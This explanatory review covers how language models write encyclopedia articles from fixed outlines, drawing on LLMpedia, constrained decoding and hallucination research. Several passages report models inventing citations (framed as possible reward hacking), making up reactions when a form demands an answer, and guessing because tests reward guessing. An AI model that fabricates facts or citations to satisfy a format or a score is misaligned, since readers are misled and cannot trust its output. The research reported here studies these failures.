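# Writing encyclopedia articles with language models from fixed outlines: structure, link confidence scores and hallucination

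## Background: how a language model comes to write an encyclopedia article

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time by predicting which word is likely to come next. If someone asks it for a Wikipedia-style article on a subject, it will write one with section headings, an opening summary and links to other articles. Researchers and companies have used language models to produce whole encyclopedias, the largest with about a million articles. The prose is usually fluent, but some of the facts are wrong, and readers can't identify the errors from the writing alone.

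The people who run these systems try to control the result through their instructions. They can give the model a fixed list of section headings to fill in, and tell it to put a number next to every link, such as 0.85, to report its confidence. Each instruction takes a sentence or two to write, and its effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

### The basic terms

The text that a person or another program gives to a model is the prompt, and whatever the model writes is a continuation of it. For a text of n words, the model works with this product:

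P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. In practice the units are often pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model assigns a high probability to ordinary human text. The training text generally includes Wikipedia. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions, but it still writes one word at a time.

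The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. True sentences often score well because many people have written them or something close to them, but a false sentence can also score well if it looks enough like the true ones.

An outline is the ordered list of section headings that the model receives before it writes. An outline for a biography might start with "Early life and education" and end with "Legacy". The headings can come from a person, a template, or the model itself in an earlier step.

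Wikipedia editors write pages in a markup language called wikitext. A line such as `== Early life and education ==` makes a section heading. Double square brackets around a name, as in `[[Tufts University]]`, make a wikilink, a link to another encyclopedia article. The marks are so regular that a short program can extract every link from an article.

A hallucination is a false or invented claim presented as fact in a model's output. One example is in LLMpedia's *Vannevar Bush*, an article that OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini wrote for a research project. Bush was the engineer who ran the main American research agency of the Second World War. He came from Everett, Massachusetts, and his father was a Universalist minister. In the generated article, he comes from Searsport, Maine, and is the son of a sea captain and a schoolteacher. The article also gives the wrong place of death (Arlington County,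 Virginia, instead of Belmont, Massachusetts), though its dates of birth and death are correct. The invented details fit together because Searsport is an old shipping town, where a sea captain would be a plausible father.

### Writing from memory and writing from documents

GPT-5-mini wrote that article by parametric generation, using only what its parameters had retained from training, with no documents or search engine. The alternative is retrieval-grounded generation, in which a search step first finds documents on the subject and adds them to the prompt so that the model can take its facts from them. In the formula, parametric generation starts the article with little more than the title to the right of the bar, while retrieval-grounded generation also includes the source text there.

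In an early experiment, *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) trained one model to write articles from web documents and another to write them from the title alone. Both models wrote about Wings Over Kansas, an aviation website that Carl Chance, a Wichita broadcaster, started in 1998. The model with documents described an aviation website with more than 1,500 pages of news, history and photographs, but it also copied the tone of its sources and opened with a fan's praise for the best site of its kind. In separate attempts, the model with only the title described Wings Over Kansas as a hit album that entered the Billboard 200 at number one, a 1965 event co-hosted by Mel Brooks, and a 2010 feature film.

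Those models were small, and the album article, which says one of the singles went platinum fifty times, is clearly not the work of a current system. But the Searsport error, from 2026, is of the same kind, though the prose is much better. When a model lacks a person's birthplace, it still gives some town a high probability after the words "born in".

### A short history

Attempts to automate Wikipedia articles predate such language models. In 2009 Christina Sauper and Regina Barzilay assembled articles about diseases and American actors by cutting passages out of web pages and arranging them according to learned templates. The neural networks that came next could reword their sources instead of copying them, which is useful because Wikipedia tends to remove copyrighted text. But they handled long inputs badly, which made them poorly suited to writing whole articles, according to *Machines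 in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia. One system in the review wrote one-sentence biographies.

Liu and colleagues got past this limit by treating a Wikipedia article as a summary of many web pages. Their system collected the pages that an article cites, added Google results, ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the title, and had a neural network write from the highest-ranked ones. They trained it on nearly 1.9 million articles. To handle the long inputs, they joined the sources and the article into one string and trained a network to continue it, which is also how most current language models work. Human raters gave the best version 4.2 out of 5 for structure and coherence, against 2.7 for passages copied from the sources. The raters judged only the writing, so their scores are not evidence that the statements were true. Most of the experiments covered only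 the opening section of an article, and the work on whole articles, like the one on Wings Over Kansas, was preliminary.

By 2024, general-purpose models could write a full article on request, and some researchers turned to the work that comes before the writing. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* that earlier systems had mostly assumed that someone else had already collected the sources or drawn up the outline. Their system, STORM, searches the web, uses what it finds to help build an outline, and then writes the article section by section with citations. They judged that letting the model write from memory, though simpler, leaves articles short on detail and prone to hallucination, particularly on obscure subjects.

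In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia, a commercial rival to Wikipedia with on the order of a million articles. The company has not disclosed how it makes them. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) found leftover exchanges with software tools in some of the articles, which suggests that Grokipedia's model writes from retrieved pages.

LLMpedia, an encyclopedia built by Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski in Dresden, uses no retrieval. They wanted to find out what a model has in memory without picking the questions themselves, since an ordinary test covers only what its authors thought to ask. Three models wrote about 1.3 million articles from memory. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, the freely downloadable models DeepSeek and Llama wrote about 120,000 each, and smaller runs on single topics made up the rest. The commercial models cost roughly $3,500, including all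 the side experiments. Saeed and Razniewski released the prompts, articles and fact-checking results, which makes LLMpedia the best documented case of its kind. Its models are not the strongest of late 2026, and GPT-5-mini was chosen partly because it was cheap. In a random sample, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of LLMpedia's claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers, and a leading model today may well make fewer errors.

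### How a generated encyclopedia grows

Saeed and Razniewski started LLMpedia with one subject, Vannevar Bush, and took the rest of its million subjects from links in articles that the model had already written.

The model writes the article on Bush in Wikitext, and a program extracts the wikilinks, merges trivial variants such as "U.S." and "US", and drops names that the encyclopedia already has. The program then asks the model which of the remaining names deserve their own articles. The model rejects "Engineer" but accepts "Office of Scientific Research and Development". A further step checks for duplicates under different names, such as Germany and Deutschland. The names left after this join a queue, which the model works through in order. The links in each new article go through the same steps and add more names to the end of the queue.

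An article's hop is the number of link steps between it and the starting subject. Bush is hop 0. The article on him had 77 links, of which 58 were kept, and those 58 subjects are hop 1. One of them is the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that Bush directed. LLMpedia's article on it had 72 links and added 35 new subjects to the queue. These are hop 2, as are the new subjects from the other hop 1 articles.

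Searsport, Bush's false birthplace, was also among the 58. The model had linked it like any other name, so it became the subject of a full LLMpedia article, *Searsport, Maine*, at hop 1. That article queued 33 subjects, two of which became the hop 2 articles *Waldo County, Maine* and *Maine*. These queued 50 and 44 more subjects, respectively. *Waldo County, Maine* then led to *Northport, Maine* at hop 3.

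| Hop | Subjects at this hop (GPT-5-mini) | One path through the links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Vannevar Bush |
| 1 | 58 | Searsport, Maine |
| 2 | 2,344 | Waldo County, Maine |
| 3 | 40,923 | Northport, Maine |

Hops 4 to 6 hold the remaining million or so. Growth slows because more and more links lead to subjects the encyclopedia already has. The Northport article had 33 links and yielded two new subjects. Over the whole run, about 12.5 million links went into the filters, and the first step removed more than four fifths of them as repeats.

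The filters could not have stopped the Searsport branch, because no step tests whether the sentence around a link is true. The filters test whether a name belongs to a particular thing, whether that thing merits an article, and whether the name is new, and Searsport passes all three tests.

This one error probably did less harm than the size of the branch suggests. Searsport is a real town, and an encyclopedia of a million articles would surely have reached Maine by another route; LLMpedia records only the first article that led to each subject. The error did more to change what the model wrote about first. DeepSeek started from the same name, but its *Vannevar Bush* article has the correct birthplace, and its encyclopedia grew from 36 links instead of 58. Early differences like these add up. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models, only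 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three sets. They attribute this to real differences in what the models know, since changing the starting subject for a single model makes much less difference.

A link causes more trouble when the name in it is wrong. DeepSeek's encyclopedia contains a second biography of Vannevar Bush, LLMpedia's *Vannever Bush*, with an "e" in place of the second "a". It came from a link in the article on the physicist Alfred L. Loomis, and it misspells the name throughout. Llama's encyclopedia also has a *Vannever Bush*, which came from an article on digital libraries. GPT-5-mini wrote at least three articles on the science policy report that Bush delivered in 1945: LLMpedia's *Vannevar Bush report*, its *Bush Report (1945)*, and its *Science, The Endless Frontier*, which is the report's real title. The steps for catching duplicates missed all of these.

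The subject exists in each of those cases, but the procedure is the same when it doesn't. The next prompt contains the bare name, a set of headings and an instruction to write about 700 words, but nothing from the article where the link appeared. A model that follows the instruction will write the article, and the links in that article can go into the queue too. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper on the public website, therefore warn readers that a page's presence is no evidence that its subject exists.

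LLMpedia's prompts include both of the usual controls: a fixed outline and, in one variant, a confidence score that the model gives each link. Links that score below 0.75 are dropped before they can become articles. An outline might keep the model on topic, but it might also require the model to fill a section it has no information about. A score could catch a false birthplace only if the model gave the wrong town, Searsport, a lower score than it would have given the right one, Everett. There is no obvious reason to expect this from a model that has just stated the wrong town confidently. How does a fixed structure affect an article's accuracy, and can a model's own confidence scores find the errors?

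## Telling the model which sections and format to use

Saeed and Razniewski call the model twice for every LLMpedia article, once for the outline and once for the text. In the outline call, the model receives the subject's name and should return six or seven suitable headings as JSON, a text format that programs can read. A program pastes the list unchanged into the prompt for the article, and the model has to use every heading word for word and in order.

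| | Vannevar Bush | Hammurabi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early Life and Education | Rise to Power in Babylon |
| 2 | Engineering Career and Raytheon | Military Campaigns and Territorial Expansion |
| 3 | Wartime Science Leadership and the OSRD | The Code of Hammurabi |
| 4 | As We May Think and the Memex | Administrative and Economic Reforms |
| 5 | National Science Foundation | Role within Ancient Babylon |
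| 6 | Legacy and Influence | Death and Legacy |

The Bush outline comes from the general encyclopedia. The Hammurabi outline comes from a smaller run on Ancient Babylon, in which every outline must include a section connecting the subject to the topic. Hammurabi's outline therefore includes "Role within Ancient Babylon", even though the connection is obvious for a king of Babylon.

Asking for the outline in one call and the article in a second, rather than both at once, puts the whole outline in the prompt before the model starts the article. The model then predicts every word of the article given all the headings. That should make it less likely to mention the memex, Vannevar Bush's imagined machine for storing and linking documents, in the section on his childhood. The reason Saeed and Razniewski give is consistency. Every model follows the same rules, but the headings can still differ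 between an article on a king and one on a chemical compound.

### The rules for the article

The article prompt is about a page long. Saeed and Razniewski don't explain every rule in it, but most of the reasons are easy to infer from what happens to the article afterwards.

The article should start with an infobox, the panel of basic facts at the top of many Wikipedia pages, if the subject suits one. The subject's name comes next, in bold, followed by a lead of two to four sentences. This fixed opening prevents the chatty remarks that models often put at the start of a reply. When two subjects later look like duplicates, the model compares roughly the first 30 words of each lead, which works only if those words explain what the subject is.

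The prompt doesn't specify which fields the infobox should have, and the models choose different ones. In their paper on the public website, Saeed and Razniewski compare three articles on the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scientific society. GPT-5-mini's infobox lists an abbreviation, a type, a headquarters and a region served. The other two models use fewer fields or different ones, though all three give 1962 as the founding year.

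The default target length is 716 words, Wikipedia's average. Without a target, one model might write stubs and another long essays, so differences in their errors would partly reflect differences in length. All three models exceeded the target on average, with 885 words for GPT-5-mini, 845 for Llama and 739 for DeepSeek.

Only proper nouns may become links: people, places, organizations, laws, works and so on. The prompt bans links on general words such as "government" and on academic disciplines. A link on "engineer" could start a thin article about engineers, with more links of the same kind. The model also may not link to the subject itself, to its other names, or to phrases like "History of Vannevar Bush". Otherwise the encyclopedia could fill up with articles about Bush. (The prompt sets quotas for the number of links too, which have more to do with invention than with layout.)

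The models break these rules often enough that LLMpedia needs its link filter. In Saeed and Razniewski's worked example, the links from the Bush article include "engineer", "inventor" and "History of Vannevar Bush", all of which the prompt forbids. Over the whole run, the filter rejected about 553,000 of GPT-5-mini's candidate links, nearly all as "not a named entity". The filter also rejects real names that are too minor for an article, so not every rejected link broke the rules.

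The prompt forbids footnotes, web addresses and a references section. The model would write any citation from memory, like the rest of the text. An invented citation is arguably worse than none, because it suggests that someone checked the sentence.

For the general encyclopedia, the prompt requires the model to use each heading exactly as given and in order. The stricter prompt for single-topic runs forbids the model from adding, removing, renaming, merging or reordering sections. A model with more freedom might combine two thin sections or add a conclusion.

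A short program could check nearly all of this without any knowledge of Vannevar Bush. The closest thing to a rule about truth is in the default persona, a short instruction on tone included in every prompt. Under this instruction, the model should acknowledge uncertainty and prefer claims supported by evidence, but no program in the system tests whether it does.

### Fixed templates and tailored outlines

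The older way to control structure is a fixed template, with the same headings for every subject of a given kind. It needs no extra call to the model and makes articles easy to compare. But a template for people doesn't work for chemical compounds, and an encyclopedia of a million subjects would need many templates.

Tailored outlines avoid that problem, but the model writes them from memory too, so they can contain mistakes of their own. Their headings also claim more. "Career" would be safe for almost anyone, while "Engineering Career and Raytheon" already asserts that Bush had something to do with Raytheon. (He did, as one of its founders.)

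Saeed and Razniewski cite *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia-Style Survey Generation* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that outlines improve generated articles. Gao, Jiang and colleagues had several models write short overviews of 99 topics in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They started from 100 human-written articles, all with the same five sections (introduction, history, key ideas, applications and variations) of 50 to 150 words each. They gave the models one of these articles, on a technique called Word2Vec, as an example.

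The simplest prompt gave the topic, the five headings and the word limits. Other versions added the Word2Vec article as an example, a description of what belongs in each section, or both. Gao and colleagues scored the results against the human articles. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, GPT-4's score rose from 26.7 with the simplest prompt to 30.1 with the example and 31.5 with the example and descriptions. But PaLM 2's score barely changed, and the smaller of two Llama 2 models fell from 27.7 to 25.8 with both additions.

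All of these prompts contained the same five headings, so the study can't show whether an outline is better than none. It does show that a strong 2023 model wrote something closer to the human article when the prompt included an example to imitate and explained what each section was for. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because copying an example's style raises word overlap by itself.

The ratings by human experts are more informative. In a preliminary round, four experts gave articles on 20 topics scores from 1 to 5. Adding the section descriptions to GPT-4's prompt raised completeness from 3.50 to 3.93. Factuality rose from 3.91 to 4.07, and freedom from hallucination from 4.52 to 4.56, a negligible change with so few topics. The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 cover what each section should, with little effect on its accuracy.

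Errors also varied by section. With the best prompt, two experts found the most under "History" and "Introduction" and the fewest under "Applications". Missing information was the most common fault. In its history of knowledge graphs, GPT-4 credited the idea to Google in 2012, although researchers had worked on semantic networks, an earlier form of it, since 1960. Gao and colleagues also noticed that GPT models often filled "Applications" with sentences vague enough to fit any topic in the field, for instance that it has a wide range of applications. Because such sentences are hard to get wrong, the low error count somewhat overstates the quality of that section.

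Some of the articles followed the headings but didn't contain what the prompt requested. The word "survey" in the prompt meant an overview, but on one topic the model wrote a questionnaire. Under "Introduction", readers were asked to rate their knowledge of the subject, and under "History", whether they knew who had proposed the idea.

A system can also combine the two approaches. *InteractiveSurvey* (2025) describes a program that drafts literature surveys from a three-level template with some titles already in place. The model fills in the blanks, and it followed the required format much better this way than when it had to produce the whole outline.

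*SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) compares outlines written by models with those of published surveys. In computer science, the generated outlines usually had five to eight main sections, about as many as the human ones, but the headings mostly differed. The best system's match score for main sections was 38.5% in computer science and 45.4% in medicine. The score falls when a system misses a human heading or adds one of its own. A different heading isn't necessarily a bad one, since two human experts would also divide a field differently.

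LLMpedia's outlines changed even when the subject stayed the same. In the runs on single topics, Saeed and Razniewski had the models write about the same subjects under neutral, left-leaning and conservative personas. They divided the number of headings shared by two versions by the number of distinct headings across both, so 1 means identical outlines. GPT-5-mini scored between 0.02 and 0.06, and Llama between 0.77 and 0.98. This measure probably exaggerates GPT-5-mini's changes, since a small rewording makes a heading count as new. Still, a few sentences about tone replaced almost all of GPT-5-mini's headings, while Llama nearly used a fixed template.

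### How well models keep to the structure

LLMpedia's articles should have six or seven sections. GPT-5-mini's averaged 6.0, DeepSeek's 5.2 and Llama's only 2.1.

Llama's figure has at least two possible explanations. Llama may have written short outlines and followed them, or it may have written full outlines and then left out most of the headings. The averages don't distinguish between these, and they don't show whether most articles had about two sections or whether some had six and others none. Llama probably wasn't just stopping early, because its articles were nearly as long as GPT-5-mini's. Saeed and Razniewski logged the outlines along with the articles, so comparing them could show whether Llama followed its outlines, but their paper doesn't report this comparison.

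Early stopping is a problem in longer texts. He, Yang and colleagues (*On Stable Long-Form Generation*, 2026) asked models for documents of 5 to 500 sections and ran each request five times. With up to 50 sections, the models failed about half the time, and with more than 50 they all failed. In a test that required 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Some models stopped after a few sections and added a polite closing remark. Others wrote the opening sections in order and then skipped to the last one.

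Those models were old by 2026, and a 100-section document has little in common with a six-section encyclopedia article. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests newer models on shorter texts with more intricate rules. It has 600 prompts, each paired with a program that checks the response. The prompts vary in how deeply their rules are nested. A rule with no nesting, such as writing only in lowercase, applies to the whole response. With one level of nesting, a rule applies to a part that another rule requires. For example, one prompt asks for a rap about an abyss with a section headed "Imagery" and requires that section to be in capitals. A response passes only if it satisfies every rule in its prompt.

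| Levels of nesting | GPT-5.5: responses that passed | Claude Opus 4.6: responses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 22.7% |

These were the two best of the seven models. None of the other five passed more than 6% of the prompts with three levels. Most of the hardest rules involved counting characters, words, sentences or paragraphs. Required headings weren't among the five hardest.

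LLMpedia's prompt would be near the top of this table. Its headings apply to the whole article, and its limit of two to four sentences applies only to the lead. Mao and Chen's rules are deliberately odd, and stronger models have come out since, so the percentages don't carry over to encyclopedia articles. But they suggest that a model can follow each rule most of the time and still break at least one in a large share of its responses. Over a million articles, many pages would then break a rule.

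### Asking for a format and enforcing it

LLMpedia requests its headings in the prompt but does not enforce them. The model will probably use them because of its training, but it can still write a different heading or none.

The software that runs a model can take this freedom away, using a method called constrained decoding. At each step, the software works out which of the possible next words would keep the output valid, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and lets the model choose from the rest:

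P′(w | text so far) = P(w | text so far) / Z if w is allowed, and 0 if it isn't

Z is the total probability of the allowed words, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rules for valid output form a grammar. For JSON, the software can build the grammar from a schema, which lists the fields the output must have and the type of value in each. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives an example schema with one field, "value", which must hold a number. The output has to begin with a curly bracket. Once the model is partway through the field's name, another opening bracket would be invalid, so the software rules it out.

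Enforcing the format through constrained decoding works very well. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a version of GPT-4o scored 93% with training alone and 100% when constrained decoding was added. The output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit partway through.

LLMpedia shows what can go wrong when the output format isn't enforced. In the step that decides which links deserve articles, the model has to return its verdicts as JSON. The filter rejected 270,157 of Llama's candidate links, 48% of all its rejections for Llama, only because the program couldn't find a usable verdict in the reply. GPT-5-mini lost 556 links this way and DeepSeek lost 3,177.

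Strangely, Saeed and Razniewski also report that 99.7% of Llama's replies in this step were valid JSON. Part of the explanation is that one unusable reply loses a whole batch of links. Many replies may also have been valid JSON without the fields the program required. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide distinguishes between these two requirements. The company's older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while the newer feature also makes the output follow the schema.

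He and colleagues built a similar method to enforce an outline in long documents. Once a section reaches its target length, their software waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then sharply raises the probability of the next section's title. If no pause comes, it does so anyway after a short delay. It also stops the model from ending the document before the last section. On the test with 100 sections, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words without the method and 15,651 with it. Another language model graded the quality of its stories, and the score was 86.7% both with and without the method. Since these were stories, the score doesn't measure factual accuracy.

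Better formatting brings a limited gain on tasks with right and wrong answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to call the correct software function with the correct inputs. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose output was already valid, a schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid outputs by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points, presumably because it fixed the format of some answers that were otherwise correct.

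*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found the same pattern in five small models. Enforcement made every output valid and fixed mistakes such as writing a price as text instead of a number, but it couldn't correct a model that misunderstood the task. One task required a web search and then an email. The smallest model left out the email with or without enforcement, because the schema accepted output with only one action. A larger model included both actions and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

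Enforcing a format might do some harm. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models sometimes need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can interfere with this, producing what the paper calls "wrong answer, valid schema". This is less of a concern for large models, and for outlines, which don't constrain the text between the headings.

The facts are in that free text. Saeed and Razniewski's paper includes a short sample of an article on Vannevar Bush that gives his birthplace as Everett, while the full article gives it as Searsport. Both names are proper nouns, make acceptable links and fit under a heading about early life, so either would satisfy a prompt that asks for the format or a grammar that enforces it. To exclude Searsport, someone would have to put the right birthplace into the grammar. Doing that for a million subjects would require already having the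 facts that the model is meant to recall.

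## How demands for structure can lead a model to invent

A format can't give a model a fact that it lacks. It might, though, push the model to write something false where the fact should go. The argument has four steps:

1. A heading, a link quota or an infobox field asks for content.
2. On some subjects, the model doesn't have that content.
3. The prompt gives the model no acceptable way to leave the place empty.
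4. So the model makes something up.

LLMpedia's prompts only partly fit this argument. The model can leave out the infobox, and the default persona allows it to express uncertainty. But the headings are compulsory, and in the single-topic runs the prompt requires paragraphs under every one. Links with confidence scores are also compulsory.

### The link quotas

Under the general prompt, a famous subject should have 50 to 100 distinct links and a lesser-known one 15 to 30. The same prompt demands at least three to five links per sentence. With sentences of about 22 words, an article of the target length would need roughly 100 to 160 links:

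716 words ÷ 22 ≈ 32.5 sentences

32.5 × 3 ≈ 98 links

32.5 × 5 ≈ 163 links

For a famous subject, the lower figure just fits under the limit of 100. For a lesser-known subject, the two rules conflict unless the article links each name several times or has about ten sentences of 70 words each.

GPT-5-mini ended up somewhere in between. Its articles averaged 70.6 links in 885 words. At the same sentence length that is fewer than two links per sentence, but it is more than twice the maximum for a lesser-known subject. (The average includes famous subjects, but an encyclopedia of a million articles can't have many of those.)

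A quota's effect on accuracy depends on how the model meets it. Suppose a model knows eight names connected with a village in Maine and has to list 15. It could add links to Maine, New England and the Atlantic Ocean, which would be dull but harmless. It could also name people as notable residents when they never lived there. Saeed and Razniewski didn't compare prompts with different quotas, so their results can't show which is more common.

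Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two citations. In the versions trained to follow instructions, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. For a third of the questions no genuine source existed, so a model could supply the citations only by inventing them.

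These models were fairly small, and the best commercial ones may well invent less. A citation is also easier to get wrong than a link, because its title and authors have to belong to the same real work. Still, demands for citations and for links both require a minimum number of names, and a model can't put a disclaimer inside a name.

### Headings that assume something

The compulsory section on a subject's "Role within Ancient Babylon" only makes sense if the subject had one. Hammurabi did, but the run found more subjects by following links, and only the same model judged whether they were connected to Babylon. If it wrongly accepted an archaeologist who dug only in Egypt, it would still have to write about the archaeologist's role in Babylon, and the accurate text would be one sentence saying there was none.

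A compulsory heading works much like a loaded question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) gave widely used models questions with false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the assumptions. They were only slightly more accurate than other models, and their performance still depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption. A compulsory heading expresses its assumption about as strongly as possible. If the article is about an obscure archaeologist, the model may also know nothing that would contradict the heading, so it could do worse than on a common medical myth.

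Tailored outlines should make this less of a problem in LLMpedia's general run, because a model that picks its own headings will probably pick topics it can write about. But it must produce six or seven headings whether the subject is Vannevar Bush or a small village, and the next prompt presents the headings' assumptions as fact.

### Running out of facts

Whether a model knows enough to fill an article depends partly on how much the prompt asks for. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Wikipedia or a Google search supported 94.5% of the facts when the requested length was 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words.

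If the long biographies contained everything in the short ones, about 10.5% of the facts they added lacked support, nearly double the 5.5% in the first 100 words. Some of the unsupported facts may be true but hard to find online. Support fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%, for 140 subjects that weren't people, such as the Hendra virus.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that early mistakes cause later ones. They put an error into the opening sentence of each biography and had the model continue, and the rest came out no worse. Another was that accuracy falls as the preceding text gets longer. In a 200-word section on a person's career, about 92.5% of the claims were supported whether 100 or 400 words came before it.

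The supported explanation was that the model runs out of reliable facts on a topic and then uses less reliable ones. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on either early life or career, 86.0% of the facts had support, compared with 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% with a single topic and 85.4% with both.

So a longer article does contain more errors, as the pressure argument predicts, but dividing it into topics seems to help. LLMpedia's target allows about 120 words per section, far fewer than the 400 in this experiment. Six headings spread the demand over more of the model's knowledge when it has learned a lot about the subject, but for a village about which it has learned only two facts, they mostly add sections it has no facts to fill.

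### Formats with no place for "unknown"

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether format rules make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a strict format, though strict formats could help with classification by limiting the possible answers. Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair in *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding.

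In later tests, most of the harm came from the prompt and little from the decoder. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to solve problems in JSON and three other formats. In six open models, they found a significant effect for 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, asking for the format was enough to produce the effect. The newer commercial models lost little or no performance when asked for a format that was not enforced.

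Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and the format the same and changed only whether software enforced the format. In their open models, enforcement matched or improved accuracy. They also explain why with a short proof. Over all the steps of an answer, the rescaling in constrained decoding changes the probability of the correct answer Y to:

P′(Y) = P(Y) / Z if Y fits the format, and 0 if it doesn't

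Z is the product of the shares of probability that remain valid at each step, so it is never more than 1, and dividing P(Y) by it can't make P(Y) smaller. Enforcing the format therefore can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as that answer fits the format.

The questions in all these tests had answers. When the correct answer is "unknown" and the form has no place for it, its probability is zero, and the model has to write something else.

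*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether demands for structure lead models to invent details. The models read a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in ordinary prose, in a JSON form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table gives the share of responses that invented reactions.

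| Model | Prose | Form accepting "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case because it almost never invented anything until the form required it. Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form every time, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. All nine open models in the study invented reactions every time the form required an answer, but most did so nearly as often in prose, so the form made little difference for them.

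The type of field also affected how often the model invented content. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls without transcripts. It had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list, and invented one in all 20 trials. The list of complaints had a minimum length, and the model made up complaints in three trials. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quotation was available, and it did.

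A section under a heading is more like the quotation field than the mood field, because it has room for a sentence such as "Little is known about her childhood." The link quota is closer to the list of complaints. This evidence suggests that headings put less pressure on a model to invent than quotas do, at least for a model as careful as GPT-5.5.

Usman's models had one big advantage, though, because the support ticket in the prompt made it explicit that nobody had transcribed the call. A model writing from memory has to detect without any such notice that it lacks a fact, such as where someone was born.

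A model can fill in a form completely but incorrectly, even when it has been given the facts. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models which followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can still invent an answer when it is allowed to leave a blank.

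Part of it concerns the initial training. Even if the training text contains no errors, the trained model will make some. To show this, Kalai and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false, on a test that is half true statements and half random false ones. They then prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

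The error rate on the left is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and δ is usually small after this training. Birthdays are one example. No pattern connects a person with a date, so for people whose birthdays weren't in the training text, sorting true dates from false ones is close to guessing, with an error rate near one half. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the second term is tiny. The model's error rate on these birthdays must then be close to 100%. A related result covers facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

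Grading is the other part of the explanation. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p then earns p points on average, which is more than zero whenever p is. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero only when p is above one half. Companies train and choose their models with tests that don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

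An encyclopedia prompt with compulsory sections is somewhat like one of these exams. But rarity explains some errors better than others. It can explain a mistake about a village doctor whose birthplace appears on only one web page. It probably doesn't explain why a model would give Searsport as Vannevar Bush's birthplace, since the correct one appears on a great many pages.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that Kalai and colleagues' account presupposes a model that can represent facts and notice when one is missing. It argues that hallucination comes from the nature of generative models, and that better incentives can't connect them to the world. This is a fair challenge to the hope that new grading rules will solve the problem, but it is a one-sided description of Kalai and colleagues' argument, half of which is about errors that arise before any grading. *On the Fundamental Limits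 of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, that some hallucination is unavoidable and incentives add to it.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other possible explanations alongside the grading account. One draws on a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and another on evidence that human raters reward answers that agree with them. The raters' preference could matter for loaded headings, because training on such ratings might teach a model to go along with whatever the prompt assumes.

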